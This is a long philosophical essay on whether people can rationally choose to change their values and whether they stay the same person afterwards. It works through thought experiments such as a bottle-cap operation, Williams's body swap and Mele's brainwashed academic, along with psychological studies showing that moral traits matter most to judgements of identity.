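Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021) describes how people who once valued action above the life of the mind may later reverse the order, and how a choice such as becoming a parent can change a person's values. For such choices, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's proposal in his 2019 book of the same name is that Ines should give weight to her past, present and future selves and choose the option with the highest weighted total.

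In the table above, her desire for music had a strength of 9 when she was fourteen and has a strength of 8 now, while her desire for bottle caps had a strength of 1 then and has a strength of 2 now. Her future desires depend on which life she chooses, so we use the musician's 7 for the life of music and the collector's 10 for the life of bottle caps. If we give her past desires a weight of 0.2 and her present and future desires 0.4 each, music scores 0.2 × 9 + 0.4 × 8 + 0.4 × 7 = 7.8, and bottle caps score 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.

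| Weight on past, present and future | Music | Bottle caps | What she should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 7.8 | 5.0 | Refuse the operation |
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 7.5 | 6.7 | Refuse the operation |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 7.3 | 8.3 | Have the operation |

With the weight on the past fixed at 0.1, the choice reverses when the weight on the future passes about 0.69. Putting all the weight on the present returns us to judging by the values she has before the operation, and putting it all on the future gives Bykvist's comparison.

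One natural way to set the weights is by years lived and years to come. Growing up then looks reasonable, because almost all of a five-year-old's life is ahead of her, and Ines can reasonably refuse the bottle caps in middle age. But this method would give no reason to object if the surgeon had performed the same operation on Ines when she was five. Counting every past year equally also has the odd result that a woman of eighty would have to give a great deal of weight to ambitions she dropped at thirty.

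Ines could set the weights by what matters to her now, but then her present values would largely determine the result. The collector would choose different weights. If there is no upper limit to the strength of a desire, a strong enough desire can outweigh almost any choice of weights. Suppose future desires get a weight of only 0.05, but the surgeon can make the collector want bottle caps with a strength of 200. That alone adds 10 to the score for bottle caps, which is more than music could score on any weights.

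The method also assumes that the musician's 8 and the collector's 10 are on the same scale. Someone could deny that such different outlooks are comparable. Arneson wrote that if a friend accidentally swallowed the pill in his example, we should on balance be neither glad nor sad for the friend's sake. St. Jules objects that if the two lives aren't comparable, we also have no reason, for the friend's sake, to stop somebody from slipping him the pill.

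### Desires that fit their objects

Forrester's own solution is that some desires are more fitting than others. Fear is fitting when its object could harm us, and belief is fitting when it is true. Forrester thinks a desire represents its object as good, so it is fitting to the extent that the object is desirable. On this view, a person's well-being is the sum of her satisfied desires, each weighted by how fitting it is.

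Suppose Ines's desire for music would have a strength of 7 and a fit of 0.9, and the collector's desire for bottle caps a strength of 10 and a fit of 0.2. Multiplying strength by fit, we get a value to her of 6.3 for music and only 2 for bottle caps. Users of the desire machine do even worse. They come to want every injustice that occurs and want nothing to be different, and neither attitude is fitting. Growing up raises no difficulty for this account, because an adult's desire to teach the cello can be at least as fitting as a child's desire to live in a tree.

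The drawback is that the person's own desires no longer determine what is good for her. Forrester calls this only a partial departure from pure subjectivism, because what is desirable can differ from one person to another. For example, it is fitting for a dog to want dog food, but not for its owner to want it. Ines's talents and history might likewise make music more desirable for her than for her brother-in-law.

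Still, the verdict depends heavily on the figures for fit, and we can't get those from Ines's desires. Collecting can take patience and knowledge, and collectors make friends, so the right figure for bottle caps might be 0.7. If so, they are worth 7 to her and she should have the operation. To use the theory, we need an independent account of what is worth wanting, which the desire-satisfaction theory was supposed to let us do without. A rough account is probably enough for the desire machine, since wanting famines is unfitting on almost any view, but it is much less help in choosing between two respectable passions.

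### Satisfying desires and manufacturing them

Dale Dorsey tries to protect existing desires without ranking the things desired. In his example, Faith, an Air Force pilot, has long wanted to be an astronaut. She can take the last set of tests, which she would pass, or take a pill that makes her want to be an earthbound pilot instead. Her new desire would be as strong as the old one and just as well satisfied. Dorsey thinks she would be equally well off either way but should still become an astronaut, as a matter of self-interest.

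Dorsey's explanation is that being an astronaut is good for Faith because she already wants it, so she has a reason to bring it about. Being a pilot would be good for her only if she took the pill, and Dorsey denies that a fact can count in favour of an action if it is a reason only because she performs that action. Taking the pill only makes something count as good that didn't before, rather than responding to something already good. He calls changing one's future desires "aprudent", meaning that self-interest counts neither for it nor against it. If Faith takes the pill, her mistake is giving up something she had good reason to pursue.

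This fits Ines's case well. She has reasons to play, and the surgeon's promise that she would love bottle caps gives her no reason to let him operate. But people do seem to have reasons to change their desires. Yu describes a man who strongly wants to be taller but can't be, and who would be much better off wanting to be the height he is. Zinke imagines a teenager with a terrible voice who longs to be a pop star. Her parents can't satisfy that desire, so they would do well to encourage an interest in painting, sport or perhaps punk music instead.

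Dorsey might answer that these people already want to stop being frustrated, and that the change would satisfy that desire. This answer is less plausible for Heathwood's example of Steven, who lives in a cold part of North Dakota and will stay there. He has severe depression, which either of two drugs would cure completely. One would also make him prefer cold weather, and the other warm weather. He is too depressed to care what weather he will like, or whether he will get it. He should obviously take the drug that will make him enjoy living where he does, but the only reason to choose it over the other is a desire he will have only if he takes it.

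Zinke considers a rule that allows for the pop star: satisfy people's existing preferences first, and change them only if satisfying them is impossible. The rule is sensible, but Zinke can't find a way to justify it if satisfying preferences is all that matters. The natural justifications appeal to a person's autonomy or identity, so anyone who adopts the rule has accepted that something besides satisfying preferences matters.

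### Attachments that new desires can't replace

If you killed a man, creating a happier one in his place would not make up for his death. St. Jules applies the same thought to desires in what St. Jules calls a preference-affecting view. On this view, it is good to satisfy the preferences people have, but creating and satisfying a new one has no value in itself. If Arneson prefers to keep Sam, his friends and his philosophy, the pill is worse for him however much he would enjoy the new life, because new satisfactions can't outweigh the loss of old attachments.

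People can be wrong about what is good for them, often because they neglect attitudes they will have later. A young man who smokes may be ignoring how much he will mind being ill. St. Jules replies that Arneson's case is different because the smoker will mind being ill whether or not he thinks about it now, whereas Arneson will have the desires the pill creates only if he takes it. If he refuses, he isn't neglecting his own desires or anyone else's.

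This view can also explain Steven's choice, provided that creating frustrated desires is bad even though creating satisfied ones isn't good. The drug that makes him prefer warm weather would give him a desire that would go unsatisfied in North Dakota for the rest of his life.

On a preference-affecting view, it is harder to explain why parents should help their children develop new interests. St. Jules suggests that parents are often discovering dispositions the child already has. If a girl is already disposed to enjoy chess, teaching her to play satisfies that disposition and doesn't just create a desire. But Forrester points out that it would be better for a person who wanted nothing at all to gain some desires. She would have no attachments for the view to protect, so on a strict version of it she would gain nothing from the new desires in themselves, unless she was already disposed to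 enjoy what she came to want.

One compromise counts new satisfactions but requires a large gain before they can outweigh an existing attachment. St. Jules rejects this because a large enough gain would still justify changing people against their wishes. As an account of what is good for someone, though, the compromise seems more plausible than the strict view. It allows that the person without desires would benefit from having some, and it explains why a slightly more enjoyable life wouldn't make up for losing Sam. But it doesn't specify how large the gain has to be.

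### Accepting the pill

Heathwood thinks Faith has just as much reason to take her pill as to become an astronaut. If she would be equally well off either way, he can't see how self-interest could favour one option. He suspects we react to the story as we do because we dislike mind-altering pills, Faith's ambition is an old one, and being an astronaut sounds like a greater achievement, none of which should matter to a desire theorist.

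He therefore removes them. Riesen has to paint his new house white or grey. He has never had a preference about it before, and neither colour is objectively better. He now prefers white, but if he thought a little longer he would come to prefer grey, without learning anything new. He will be glad of whichever colour he chooses. Nobody thinks it would be a mistake for him to think a little longer, although this would replace his present desire just as the pill would replace Faith's.

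Yu also keeps the standard theory but thinks it usually supports refusing. People want to keep the desires that are central to who they are, and most dislike the idea of changing their minds artificially. If we imagine Faith as an ordinary person, we assume she has such desires even though the story doesn't mention them. Suppose her desire to be an astronaut has a strength of 5 and her desire to keep that desire has a strength of 3. Becoming an astronaut satisfies both, whereas if she takes the pill, she satisfies a new desire of strength 5 but frustrates her desire to keep the old one.

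| What the pill gives her | Become an astronaut | Take the pill |
|---|---|---|
| A desire to be a pilot | 5 + 3 = 8 | 5 − 3 = 2 |
| Also a desire of strength 3 to have lost the old ambition | 5 + 3 = 8 | 5 − 3 + 3 = 5 |
| Also a desire of strength 6 to have lost the old ambition | 5 + 3 = 8 | 5 − 3 + 6 = 8 |

In the last row, Yu accepts that self-interest gives Faith no reason to prefer either option, though she might still owe it to herself to take her existing commitments seriously. If the pill made the new desires even stronger, taking it would be better for her according to the theory. St. Jules's version of Arneson's pill is like this, because St. Jules stipulates that the gains outweigh all the losses, including any frustrated wish to stay the same.

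Heathwood's argument is convincing for a preference about paint. Riesen mildly prefers white but isn't attached to it, and it would be strange if he mourned the preference. Arneson loves Sam, so we can't assume the argument also holds for his marriage. A defender of the pill could say that it seems bad to us because we are thinking of Sam, whom Arneson would be abandoning. St. Jules suggests setting this aside by supposing that Sam and everyone else who loves Arneson take similar pills and are delighted with their new lives. Anyone who still thinks the pill would be bad for Arneson has to find the harm in what happens to Arneson himself.

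## Would it still be the same person?

The pill might harm Arneson by ending his existence. If a different person wakes up in his bed, Arneson gets none of the enjoyment of the new life. When Ines's husband complains that she is not the woman he married, he may likewise mean that his wife no longer exists. He could instead mean that she is alive, but that less of what matters in survival has lasted overnight than usual. Or he could mean that she has lost her sense of who she is, because she used to think of herself as a musician and now doesn't.

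These claims have very different consequences. If Ines has ceased to exist, her daughter has lost her mother, and the collector is living in a house she doesn't own. Nobody would draw either conclusion just because Ines had stopped calling herself a musician.

### What the operation leaves in place

DeGrazia (2005), in *Enhancement Technologies and Human Identity*, distinguishes numerical identity from narrative identity. Narrative identity is a person's conception of herself, including her central values, the story she would tell of her life, and the people, activities and roles she identifies with. He thinks that people who worry about mind-altering technologies often confuse the two. They argue that a drug changes someone's identity, that changing identity is grave, and that taking the drug is therefore grave. The first premise is true only of narrative identity, but the second is safe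 to assume only about numerical identity.

DeGrazia defends the biological approach to numerical identity, on which Ines exists for as long as she is alive as a human organism and could survive even in a permanent coma. She survives the bottle-cap operation on this approach, and also on views that require only the continuity of her body, because the surgeon alters her brain without replacing it.

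Most philosophers have preferred a psychological approach. Some versions require only that a basic capacity continues, such as the capacity for consciousness, and Ines keeps that. Other versions require particular psychological connections, such as remembering an experience, acting on an earlier intention, or keeping a belief, desire or character trait. The operation breaks some of these connections by ending her love of music and her plan to play the Schubert quintet, but she remembers her life and keeps most of her other attitudes. DeGrazia makes the same point about people who enhance their minds, and concludes that they survive on any serious theory.

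Parfit called these direct links psychological connectedness and stressed that connectedness is a matter of degree. He distinguished it from psychological continuity, which consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. Ines remembers little of being seven, but she remembers being twenty, and at twenty she remembered much more of her childhood. For connectedness to be strong, Parfit required at least half as many connections from one day to the next as hold in nearly every actual person's life. Suppose we could count these connections, and 10,000 usually last overnight. If the operation breaks the 2,000 involving music, 8,000 remain, well above the required 5,000.

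Parfit also argued that what matters in survival is psychological connectedness and continuity, not numerical identity. On his view, Ines could reasonably care somewhat less about the collector's future than about the future she would otherwise have had. This makes sense of her husband's complaint without implying that she has died. It is hard to say how much less she should care, because her love of music could count as one connection or as thousands. Growing up probably broke even more connections, so anyone who thinks the operation leaves too little of her has to explain why losing so much in one night is worse than losing it gradually.

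The operation certainly changes her narrative identity, but she still has one. The collector remembers the concerts and might describe herself as a woman who took a long time to find her calling. She may be much surer of who she is than the patients who felt unfamiliar to themselves after deep brain stimulation.

DeGrazia doesn't think it is wrong in itself to change someone's narrative identity if she freely consents. He considers several traits that people might regard as untouchable, including personality, intelligence and gender, and argues that none of them is. One of his examples is Christine, who lived as a man before she became a woman. She remembers her earlier life, so he thinks it would be extraordinarily implausible to say that a different individual had lived it. If the surgeon operated on Ines without her consent, we can object without claiming that he killed her.

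### One procedure, two descriptions

Our reactions to imagined cases are less tidy than these theories. *The Self and the Future* (Williams, 1970) describes a machine that swaps the information in the brains of two people, A and B. Afterwards, one of the two resulting people will receive $100,000 and the other will be tortured. Before the swap, A and B must each choose, on purely selfish grounds, which resulting person gets the money and which is tortured.

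Suppose A asks for the money to go to the person with B's body, but the experimenter gives it to the person with A's body. The person with B's body remembers making A's choice and complains that he hasn't got what he wanted. The person with A's body remembers being B and is delighted. It seems that A and B have exchanged bodies, and that A was right to care where his memories and character would go.

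Williams then describes one side of the exchange between A and B in a way that makes it seem like a different case. Someone tells me that he is going to torture me tomorrow. He adds that before the torture I will forget everything I now remember and be given false memories that match another person's past. None of this would comfort me, and the changes to my memory would give me something else to dread.

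To find out where the two descriptions part company, Williams sets out a series of six operations on A, each followed by torture:

1. A loses all his memories.
2. He loses his memories and his character also changes.
3. His character changes and he acquires fictitious memories.
4. The new character and memories match those of a real person, B.
5. They come from B's brain, and B stays as he was.
6. They come from B's brain, and B receives A's character and memories.

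A clearly has reason to fear the pain in the first case. It is hard to see why he should stop fearing it in any of the next four, since it makes no difference to him whether his false memories are copied from a real person. The sixth case differs from the fifth only in what happens to B. Yet the sixth case is also the original exchange, in which A seemed to leave his old body behind.

Someone might reply that at some point in the series it is indeterminate whether the victim is A. Williams thinks this may satisfy an onlooker but doesn't help A, who can't expect a pain that is neither his nor someone else's. We can't settle the matter by convention either, as lawyers settle who owns property, because A's fear can't sensibly depend on what other people decide to call him. Williams says he isn't at all clear which choice would be wise, though he suspects the exchange is persuasive partly because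 the experimenter has made it so neat.

In Williams's cases, the exchange looks convincing when we watch two other people go through it, but the body seems to matter when we imagine the torture happening to us. Williams points out that this is the reverse of what people often suppose, that we focus on the mind when we think of ourselves and on the body when we think of others. According to Ninan (2021), in *Williams on the self and the future*, much of the later discussion of the essay has been about how to interpret this contrast.

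The bottle-cap operation changes Ines's character, but she keeps her memories, and nobody else receives her love of music. There is no rival candidate for being Ines, so the same puzzle doesn't arise. If the surgeon told her that a dentist would drill her teeth without anaesthetic the next morning, it wouldn't reassure her to hear that she would be thinking about bottle caps by then, because she would still expect the pain to be hers.

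But Williams also explains that physical pain is a special case, because how much it hurts hardly depends on the victim's character, whereas many other evils do depend on it. A man who is terrified of heights has less reason to dread standing on a mountain if he knows he will have lost the fear by then. Similarly, Ines needn't expect to be upset if somebody sells the cello after the operation. She may still be horrified by the operation itself. Williams observes that many people are appalled by the prospect of contented madness, even though they wouldn't be once they were mad. So Ines's horror doesn't show that she expects to die.

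### Which losses seem to change a person most

In 1848 an iron rod went through the skull of Phineas Gage, a young railway worker. According to the usual story, he had been mild and responsible but became impulsive and foul-tempered. His friends reportedly said he was "no longer Gage". The British Psychological Society notes that this story is now disputed, largely because of the historian Malcolm Macmillan, and that Gage may have recovered impressively. Still, the friends' remark suggests that moral character might matter especially to whether someone seems the same person.

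In *The essential moral self*, Strohminger and Nichols (2014) tested this idea in five online studies of Americans. In the first, 148 people read about Jim, an accountant who receives replacement brain tissue after a car accident. In one version he thinks and acts as before. In each of the others he has lost either the ability to recognise objects, his memories, all his desires or his moral conscience. Participants rated their agreement that the patient was still Jim from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree).

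In the second study, 209 people considered pills that would each remove one of 62 traits. They rated the result from 0 per cent (the same person as before) to 100 per cent (completely different). In the third, 318 people imagined that a man's soul had moved into a new body, and rated how likely each of his traits was to move with it. In the fifth, 79 people imagined meeting a friend after 40 years and rated how far various changes would alter the friend's "true self".

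| What happens | Scale | Moral traits | Memory | Desires and preferences | Perception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jim has a brain transplant | 1 to 7 | 4.8 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| A pill removes a trait | 0 to 100 | 60.7 | 39.2 | 40.4 | 37.7 |
| A soul enters a new body | 1 to 7 | 4.7 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| A friend changes over 40 years | 0 to 100 | 62.3 | 36.1 | 31.1 | 29.7 |

Jim's average score was 2.3 when his thoughts and behaviour hadn't changed. Only the loss of his conscience raised it above the neutral point of 4, so even when he lost all his desires, people leaned slightly towards saying he was still Jim.

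The fourth study compared moral traits with other personality traits. In it, 118 people were told that someone's true self had survived reincarnation, and they chose which trait in each of ten pairs was more likely to have lasted. They chose honesty in 89 per cent of its pairings. Even the least popular moral trait, wholesomeness, was chosen more often (58.5 per cent) than the most popular non-moral trait, creativity (46.6 per cent).

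Some memories mattered much more than others. Losing cherished memories of time with one's parents scored 53 in the pill study, but losing memories of commuting scored only 22. Being unable to recognise loved ones scored 69, against 19 for celebrities. Strohminger and Nichols conclude that people care about memories mostly because memories are connected to relationships. They suggest that moral character matters because we rely on it when choosing friends, partners and people to work with. Rarity doesn't seem to explain the results, since people in the study of the old friend thought rarer changes had slightly less to do with his true self.

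The authors also wondered whether memories and desires define us more to ourselves than to others, as Ines's love of music might. Later research gives some reason to doubt this. Everett, Skorburg and Savulescu (2020) report in *The moral self and moral duties* that other researchers have found that children aged 8 to 10 also treat morality as especially important to identity, and that the effect holds whether people are thinking about themselves, a friend or a stranger.

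### Families living with the change

Strohminger and Nichols (2015) then surveyed 248 people who had watched someone change through illness. The volunteers came from online support groups, and about three-quarters were describing a husband, wife or domestic partner. Of the patients, 76 had frontotemporal dementia, which often impairs moral behaviour; 114 had Alzheimer's disease; and 58 had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which mainly affects movement.

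The volunteers rated how far the patient still seemed "the same person underneath", from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely). The average was 4.2 for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, 3.4 for Alzheimer's disease and 3.0 for frontotemporal dementia, though the three diseases interfered with daily life about equally. The researchers combined this question with three others, including whether the patient ever seemed like a stranger. In a statistical model that included several symptoms at once, changes in moral traits were by far the strongest predictor of the combined answers. Difficulty with language had a small effect, while memory loss, depression and changes in non-moral personality traits had no measurable effect.

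*Are spousal carers' perceptions of continuity and discontinuity within the relationship influenced by the symptoms of dementia?* supports the same conclusion. Neither memory loss nor low mood was correlated with how much continuity husbands and wives felt in their relationship with the patient.

Strohminger and Nichols also found that the carer's sense that the patient had become someone else could statistically account for the damage the disease had done to their relationship. In the Association for Psychological Science's *How Others See Our Identity Depends on Moral Traits, Not Memory*, Strohminger said that continuing to see a loved one as the same person is crucial to the health of the bond. But the same carer rated both the patient and the relationship in a single survey, so the influence could run the other way. For example, a woman whose marriage has become miserable may start to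 see her husband as a stranger. *Views on dementia among informal caregivers of people with dementia*, a review of interview studies, reports that some carers came to dislike the patient, whom they saw as manipulative, rude or selfish, and this probably biased their judgment of how much of the person was left.

### For better or worse

In *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect*, Tobia (2015) asked whether Gage's friends were reacting to the size of the change or to the fact that it was for the worse. Half of his 140 participants read a version of the story in which a kind Phineas enjoys hurting people after the accident, and half read one in which a cruel Phineas enjoys helping them. Participants then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, whether Phineas had changed but was the same person, or had died and a different person existed in his place.

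The average was 3.26 when Phineas became cruel and 2.61 when he became kind. The change was about equally large in both stories, but people were more inclined to say that Phineas was no longer the same person when he changed for the worse.

Tobia found a similar difference with an example of Parfit's. A young Russian socialist expects to inherit large estates and signs a document giving the land to the peasants, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks, because he regards his ideals as essential to him. In middle age he asks her to consent. Parfit thought she might plausibly feel she had obligations to two different people, though he didn't claim they were numerically distinct. In a new group of 140 people, the average was 3.63 for the original story and 2.85 for a version in which the young man wanted to keep the land and the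 older man wanted to give it away.

The second experiment is harder to interpret because each answer included a view about the promise. Someone who thought the wife should keep her word might have chosen the "different person" end for that reason alone. But the promise could bind her even if her husband were still the same person. If a smoker makes his wife promise not to give him a cigarette however much he begs, his begging doesn't release her, and nobody thinks he has become someone else. Likewise, if Ines had made her husband promise to have the operation reversed, the collector's protests might not settle what he should do.

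All four of Tobia's averages were also on the "same person" side of the scale. Whether a change was for better or worse affected how firmly people held that view, but his results don't show that most of them thought a bad change made someone a different person.

Tobia leaves open what follows for identity. If the direction of a change is irrelevant to numerical identity, our reactions to Gage and the Russian are poor evidence of whether each is still the same person, and "he's not the same person" may be an exaggeration like "I'm not myself today". If the direction is relevant, theories of identity have to include a judgement of value. We would then have to say either that Gage's mother had lost her son or that she was still the mother of someone who was numerically a new person.

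Another of Tobia's examples makes the second option look worse. In the novel *Flowers for Algernon*, Charlie, a man with an intellectual disability, becomes brilliant after surgery, but his intelligence later declines again. Readers tend to feel that he survives the improvement but not the decline. If that is literally true, the man at the end isn't the brilliant man. Since the brilliant man is the original Charlie, the man at the end isn't the original Charlie either, although he is very like him. It is much easier to believe that Charlie is the same man throughout.

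### What the ratings measure

The psychologists Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom object that research of this kind confuses numerical identity with similarity. As Everett and colleagues describe the objection, it makes sense to say that Jim seems like a different person without his conscience, but not that he needs a new passport or no longer owes his debts. A study by Berniūnas and Dranseika supports the distinction, though it examined memory rather than moral character. Lithuanian has one phrase for being one and the same thing and another for being the same in kind. When the researchers made clear which sense they meant, people were more willing to say that someone who had lost his memories was numerically the same person.

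The wording of the American studies also supports the objection. The pill scale ended at "completely different now", which most people would read as describing how much someone had changed. Removing psychopathy scored 74 and removing empathy scored 64, so a large change for the better could score at least as highly as one for the worse. Two of the other studies asked about the "true self". And a wife who says that her husband sometimes seems like a stranger doesn't usually mean that the man she married no longer exists.

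Strohminger and Nichols partly answer this by citing evidence that people think someone can survive in part, which suggests that the ordinary idea of identity allows for degrees. If so, their participants may have been expressing something like Parfit's view that what matters can last to a greater or lesser degree. The ratings would then be relevant to whether Ines's husband has lost part of what he loved, but not to whether she is dead.

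Everett and colleagues reply with an experiment on moral duties. They asked 290 Americans to think of someone close to them, such as a parent or friend, and imagine that a mad scientist had swapped that person's brain with a stranger's. Depending on the version of the story, the patients thought and acted as before, had lost their memories, or had lost their moral consciences. Participants said which patient, if either, was their loved one. They then learned that only one patient could have a life-saving injection, and said who should get it.

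| What the operation did to the patients | The one with the loved one's brain | The one with the loved one's body | Neither is the loved one |
|---|---|---|---|
| No psychological change | 76% | 6% | 18% |
| Lost their memories | 63% | 5% | 32% |
| Lost their consciences | 51% | 9% | 40% |

Most people would save the patient with their loved one's brain whatever had happened to the patients, but more people would save neither when the patients had no conscience. Everett and colleagues argue that people who thought a loved one had merely changed should still feel the same duties towards him. The researchers conclude that people have something like personal identity in mind, though they accept that this may not settle the dispute. They also doubt that we can strictly separate similarity from identity.

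The experiment doesn't rule out a simpler explanation. The patients without consciences no longer cared about the people they used to, and showed no emotion when the scientist threatened to torture them. A daughter might feel she owed such a father very little, even if she had no doubt that he was her father. Asking whether the patient still owns his house or has to repay a loan would be more informative, because the answers depend on whether he is the same individual and not on what he deserves.

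Morality may not be the right explanation for the ratings either. In three studies summarised on a poster, Taylor, Kalbach and Rose separated moral character from a person's purpose. One story was about Stanley, a skilled hacker with a bad character who is injured in an accident. They concluded that purpose directly affects judgements of identity and that moral character doesn't. If they are right, people who think Ines's purpose in life is to make music may see the bottle-cap operation as a larger change than the other studies suggest.

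### A change of taste and a change of conscience

The clarinet operation should hardly affect whether Ines seems to be the same person. In the pill study, losing one's enjoyment of rock music scored 29, and losing a taste for a favourite food scored 28. An old friend who had come to like classical music scored 36. But people don't see tastes as wholly superficial. They thought a soul was about as likely to carry a liking for rap music into its new body as a habit of stealing.

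No item in these studies resembles the bottle-cap operation, which takes away a devotion that has shaped most of a life. The closest are probably losing the wish to be a doctor, which scored 36, and losing the ability to appreciate art, which scored 39. Both scored far below losing empathy. But participants were rating single traits of people they knew nothing about. Ines's husband knows what music meant to her and might give a much higher figure.

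Suppose the surgeon performed a conscience operation instead. Ines would still love music and play in the quartet, but she would no longer care whether she hurt her pupils or her daughter. Judging by these studies, most people would say that this changed her more than the bottle-cap operation did. Simply counting psychological connections, as in the example of the 10,000, could easily give the opposite result, because so many of Ines's memories, plans and habits involve music. People seem to give more weight to the connections that affect how she treats others.

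Her friends might find it hard to tell whether her tastes or her morals have changed. *Putting your money where your self is* points out that the line between moral and non-moral traits is unclear. Strohminger and Nichols, for example, classed conscientious as a moral trait but industrious as a personality trait. If the collector stops turning up to lessons and sells the family cello that her daughter expected to inherit, people will think she is selfish as well as uninterested in music. But if she finds her pupils another teacher and plays in the quartet's last concert because she had promised to, they may think she is the same Ines, with an odd new hobby.

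People's judgments about whether someone is still the same person may also depend on how they feel about the new hobby. If Ines, a collector of bottle caps, woke up with a passion for the cello, Tobia's results suggest that people would more readily call her the same person if they thought music was the better pursuit. Her own view of the change might also matter. In The Brains Blog's *Neuroethics Symposium on Tobia’s “Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics”*, Jennifer Rowe asks whether people would be more inclined to see the new Gage as the old one if he consciously embraced his new character. Ines does embrace hers, which might reassure her friends or might make her seem even less like her old self.

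Even the conscience operation would leave Ines with her old obligations. If a pupil's mother had paid for ten lessons in advance and Ines now refused to give them, the mother might well say that Ines had become a different person, but she would still expect Ines to refund her.

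## How values can change without replacing the person

Ines survives the bottle-cap operation, but she did nothing to bring about her new passion. Another woman inherits a box of bottle caps from an uncle, gets curious about the breweries, and talks to other collectors. After ten years, she would rather spend an evening with her caps than at a concert. She ends up wanting what Ines now wants, but she largely brought about the change herself.

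Few people shape their values entirely on their own, since parents, teachers and luck all contribute. Philosophers have proposed several conditions that a change of values must meet to count as the person's own doing, and each has awkward cases.

### Two philosophers with the same values

In 1995 the philosopher Alfred Mele imagined two academics, Ann and Beth. Ann is extremely productive because she values philosophical work above almost everything else, and she came to value it through her own reflection. Beth is just as talented but cares more about other things. Their dean wants more work from Beth, so he hires brainwashers, who secretly give her Ann's values overnight. Beth wakes up longing to work. She is surprised, but on reflection she fully endorses her new priorities.

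If only the present structure of a person's attitudes matters, Beth is as autonomous as Ann. Frankfurt accepts this kind of conclusion, as his remarks about the willing addict show. Others think the history of a value matters too. According to 1000-Word Philosophy's *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility* (2019), many people take cases like Beth's to show that responsibility is an essentially historical concept. Mele's view is roughly that a value isn't autonomously ours if someone gave it to us by bypassing our ability to assess and control our attitudes, and we can't practically get rid of it.

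A later pair of Mele's characters helps to show that our pity for Beth doesn't come only from her new life sounding worse. Pat and Paul are both such devoted fathers that neither could bring himself to refuse his daughter a college education. Manipulators gave Paul his devotion overnight, and the next day he takes out a loan to pay for his daughter's first year of college. Many people would give Pat credit for such a decision but give Paul none, although Paul's new values are admirable.

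Sripada, in *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?*, sets out two rival explanations of why victims of brainwashing seem unfree. One is that they lack ultimate control over what they do. Philosophers who think nobody could be free if earlier events settle everything tend to favour this explanation. The other, which many of their opponents give, is that manipulation damages a person's psychological capacities. This fits a man whose captors have left him unable to think clearly, but it doesn't fit Beth very well, because she reasons as well as she did the day before.

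The best argument on Frankfurt's side is that nobody chooses their first values, and Ines was only seven when she started the cello. Mele can reply that teaching a child doesn't bypass her ability to assess her values if she hardly has that ability yet, and that good teaching helps her develop it. Ines could also have given up the cello at fifteen if she had come to think it was a waste of time.

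Suppose another team restores Beth's old values the following night, again without asking her. This team bypasses her judgement too, but it would be odd to say that her old values are no longer her own. So on a historical view, whether a value is a person's own should depend on how she first acquired it, not only on how she most recently acquired it.

Frankfurt's followers can be right that what Beth values this morning depends on her present attitudes, even though brainwashers changed them. The two sides still disagree about whether the brainwashing makes her less free or less responsible when she acts on her new values.

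### Values that extend the old ones

Perhaps Beth isn't the author of her new values because they have too little to do with her old ones. On this view, a change is a person's own if the new values fit with those she already had.

Forrester examines a version of this idea in *The Desire Machine*. People's desires are coherent when, for example, they don't want both a thing and its opposite, they want the means to their ends, and their second-order desires match their first-order ones. A change of desire is rational if it brings a person closer to reflective equilibrium, a state in which her desires fit together as well as possible. Ines might believe that the members of a quartet should be equals and also want all the best tunes for herself. If she notices the conflict and stops minding who gets the tunes, her desires become more coherent.

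The condition excludes both the bottle-cap operation and the desire machine, because neither produces a coherent extension of the desires a person starts with. But Forrester doesn't think we can tell which changes are rational from coherence alone. Beliefs have to fit new observations as well as each other, and it is unclear what could play the part of observation for desires. Dorsey has suggested that people's judgements of how good a life is, based on having lived it, could play this part. Forrester replies that each person has only one life to judge from, and that people who had used the desire machine would rate theirs very highly.

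Bad desires can also be coherent. Stalin's desire to send his enemies to Siberia fitted well with the rest of what he wanted. This is a good objection to using coherence to test whether a desire is worth having, but it doesn't matter if we only want to know whose desire it was. The desire was surely Stalin's own, and we would blame him less if it weren't.

Growing up is a harder case to explain. Forrester's adult desires are too different from the ones Forrester had at five to be a more coherent version of them, yet the change was appropriate. Similarly, Ines's childhood wish to live in a tree with her cousin could not become a wish to run a quartet just by being made more coherent.

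Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu (2017) address this in *Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value* by comparing value change to rebuilding Neurath's raft, which sailors have to repair plank by plank while afloat on it. A person can have reasons to replace one value only if she holds others that favour the replacement. She keeps some values at each step, but after enough steps she may have replaced them all. So Ines's adult values don't have to cohere with the ones she had at five, as long as each change made sense to her given what she valued at the time.

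One example is Scrooge, the miser in *A Christmas Carol*. The ghosts show him that he will die alone and despised if he doesn't change. This moves him because he already thinks that would be terrible. His whole way of life changes, but he can explain why.

Even the raft analogy doesn't account for all of growing up, because people can acquire good values without bringing about the change themselves. At thirteen Ines became interested in boys, though nothing she had valued at twelve gave her a reason to. She didn't bring about that change, but nobody would say that something had gone wrong.

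People can also acquire coherent values through rewiring. Suppose the surgeon notices that Ines cares about musicians and about fairness, and gives her an overnight passion for the musicians' union. It fits everything else she values, and her friends say it is just like her. She will probably keep it after thinking it over. But the passion is still the surgeon's work, even though Ines might have developed it herself if he had just given her something to read about the union.

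### Acting for a value one doesn't yet hold

The pamphlet would have given Ines reasons. A change seems to be a person's own doing when she makes it because she sees something worthwhile in what she is coming to value, but it is hard to see how this is possible if the value is really new. Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, sets out the difficulty by adapting a paradox from the philosopher Galen Strawson. If the new value follows from values she already has, she is only working out what she was already committed to. If it doesn't, nothing she valued explains why she adopted it, so the change isn't her doing.

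Callard thinks that approving of a value can't create it either. Ines could judge that, given her other values, she ought to care about the union, and still not care about it. She could go to meetings until she did, which Callard calls self-cultivation. But she would be relying on values she already had throughout, so on Callard's view she would still be carrying out old commitments.

Callard's answer is aspiration, a process in which people work to acquire a value that they don't yet fully appreciate (*Proleptic Reasons*, 2016). Her best-known example is learning to appreciate classical music. Someone who takes a music class only to get an easy grade isn't aspiring, because he knows exactly what he wants and would be happy to get it without learning to appreciate anything.

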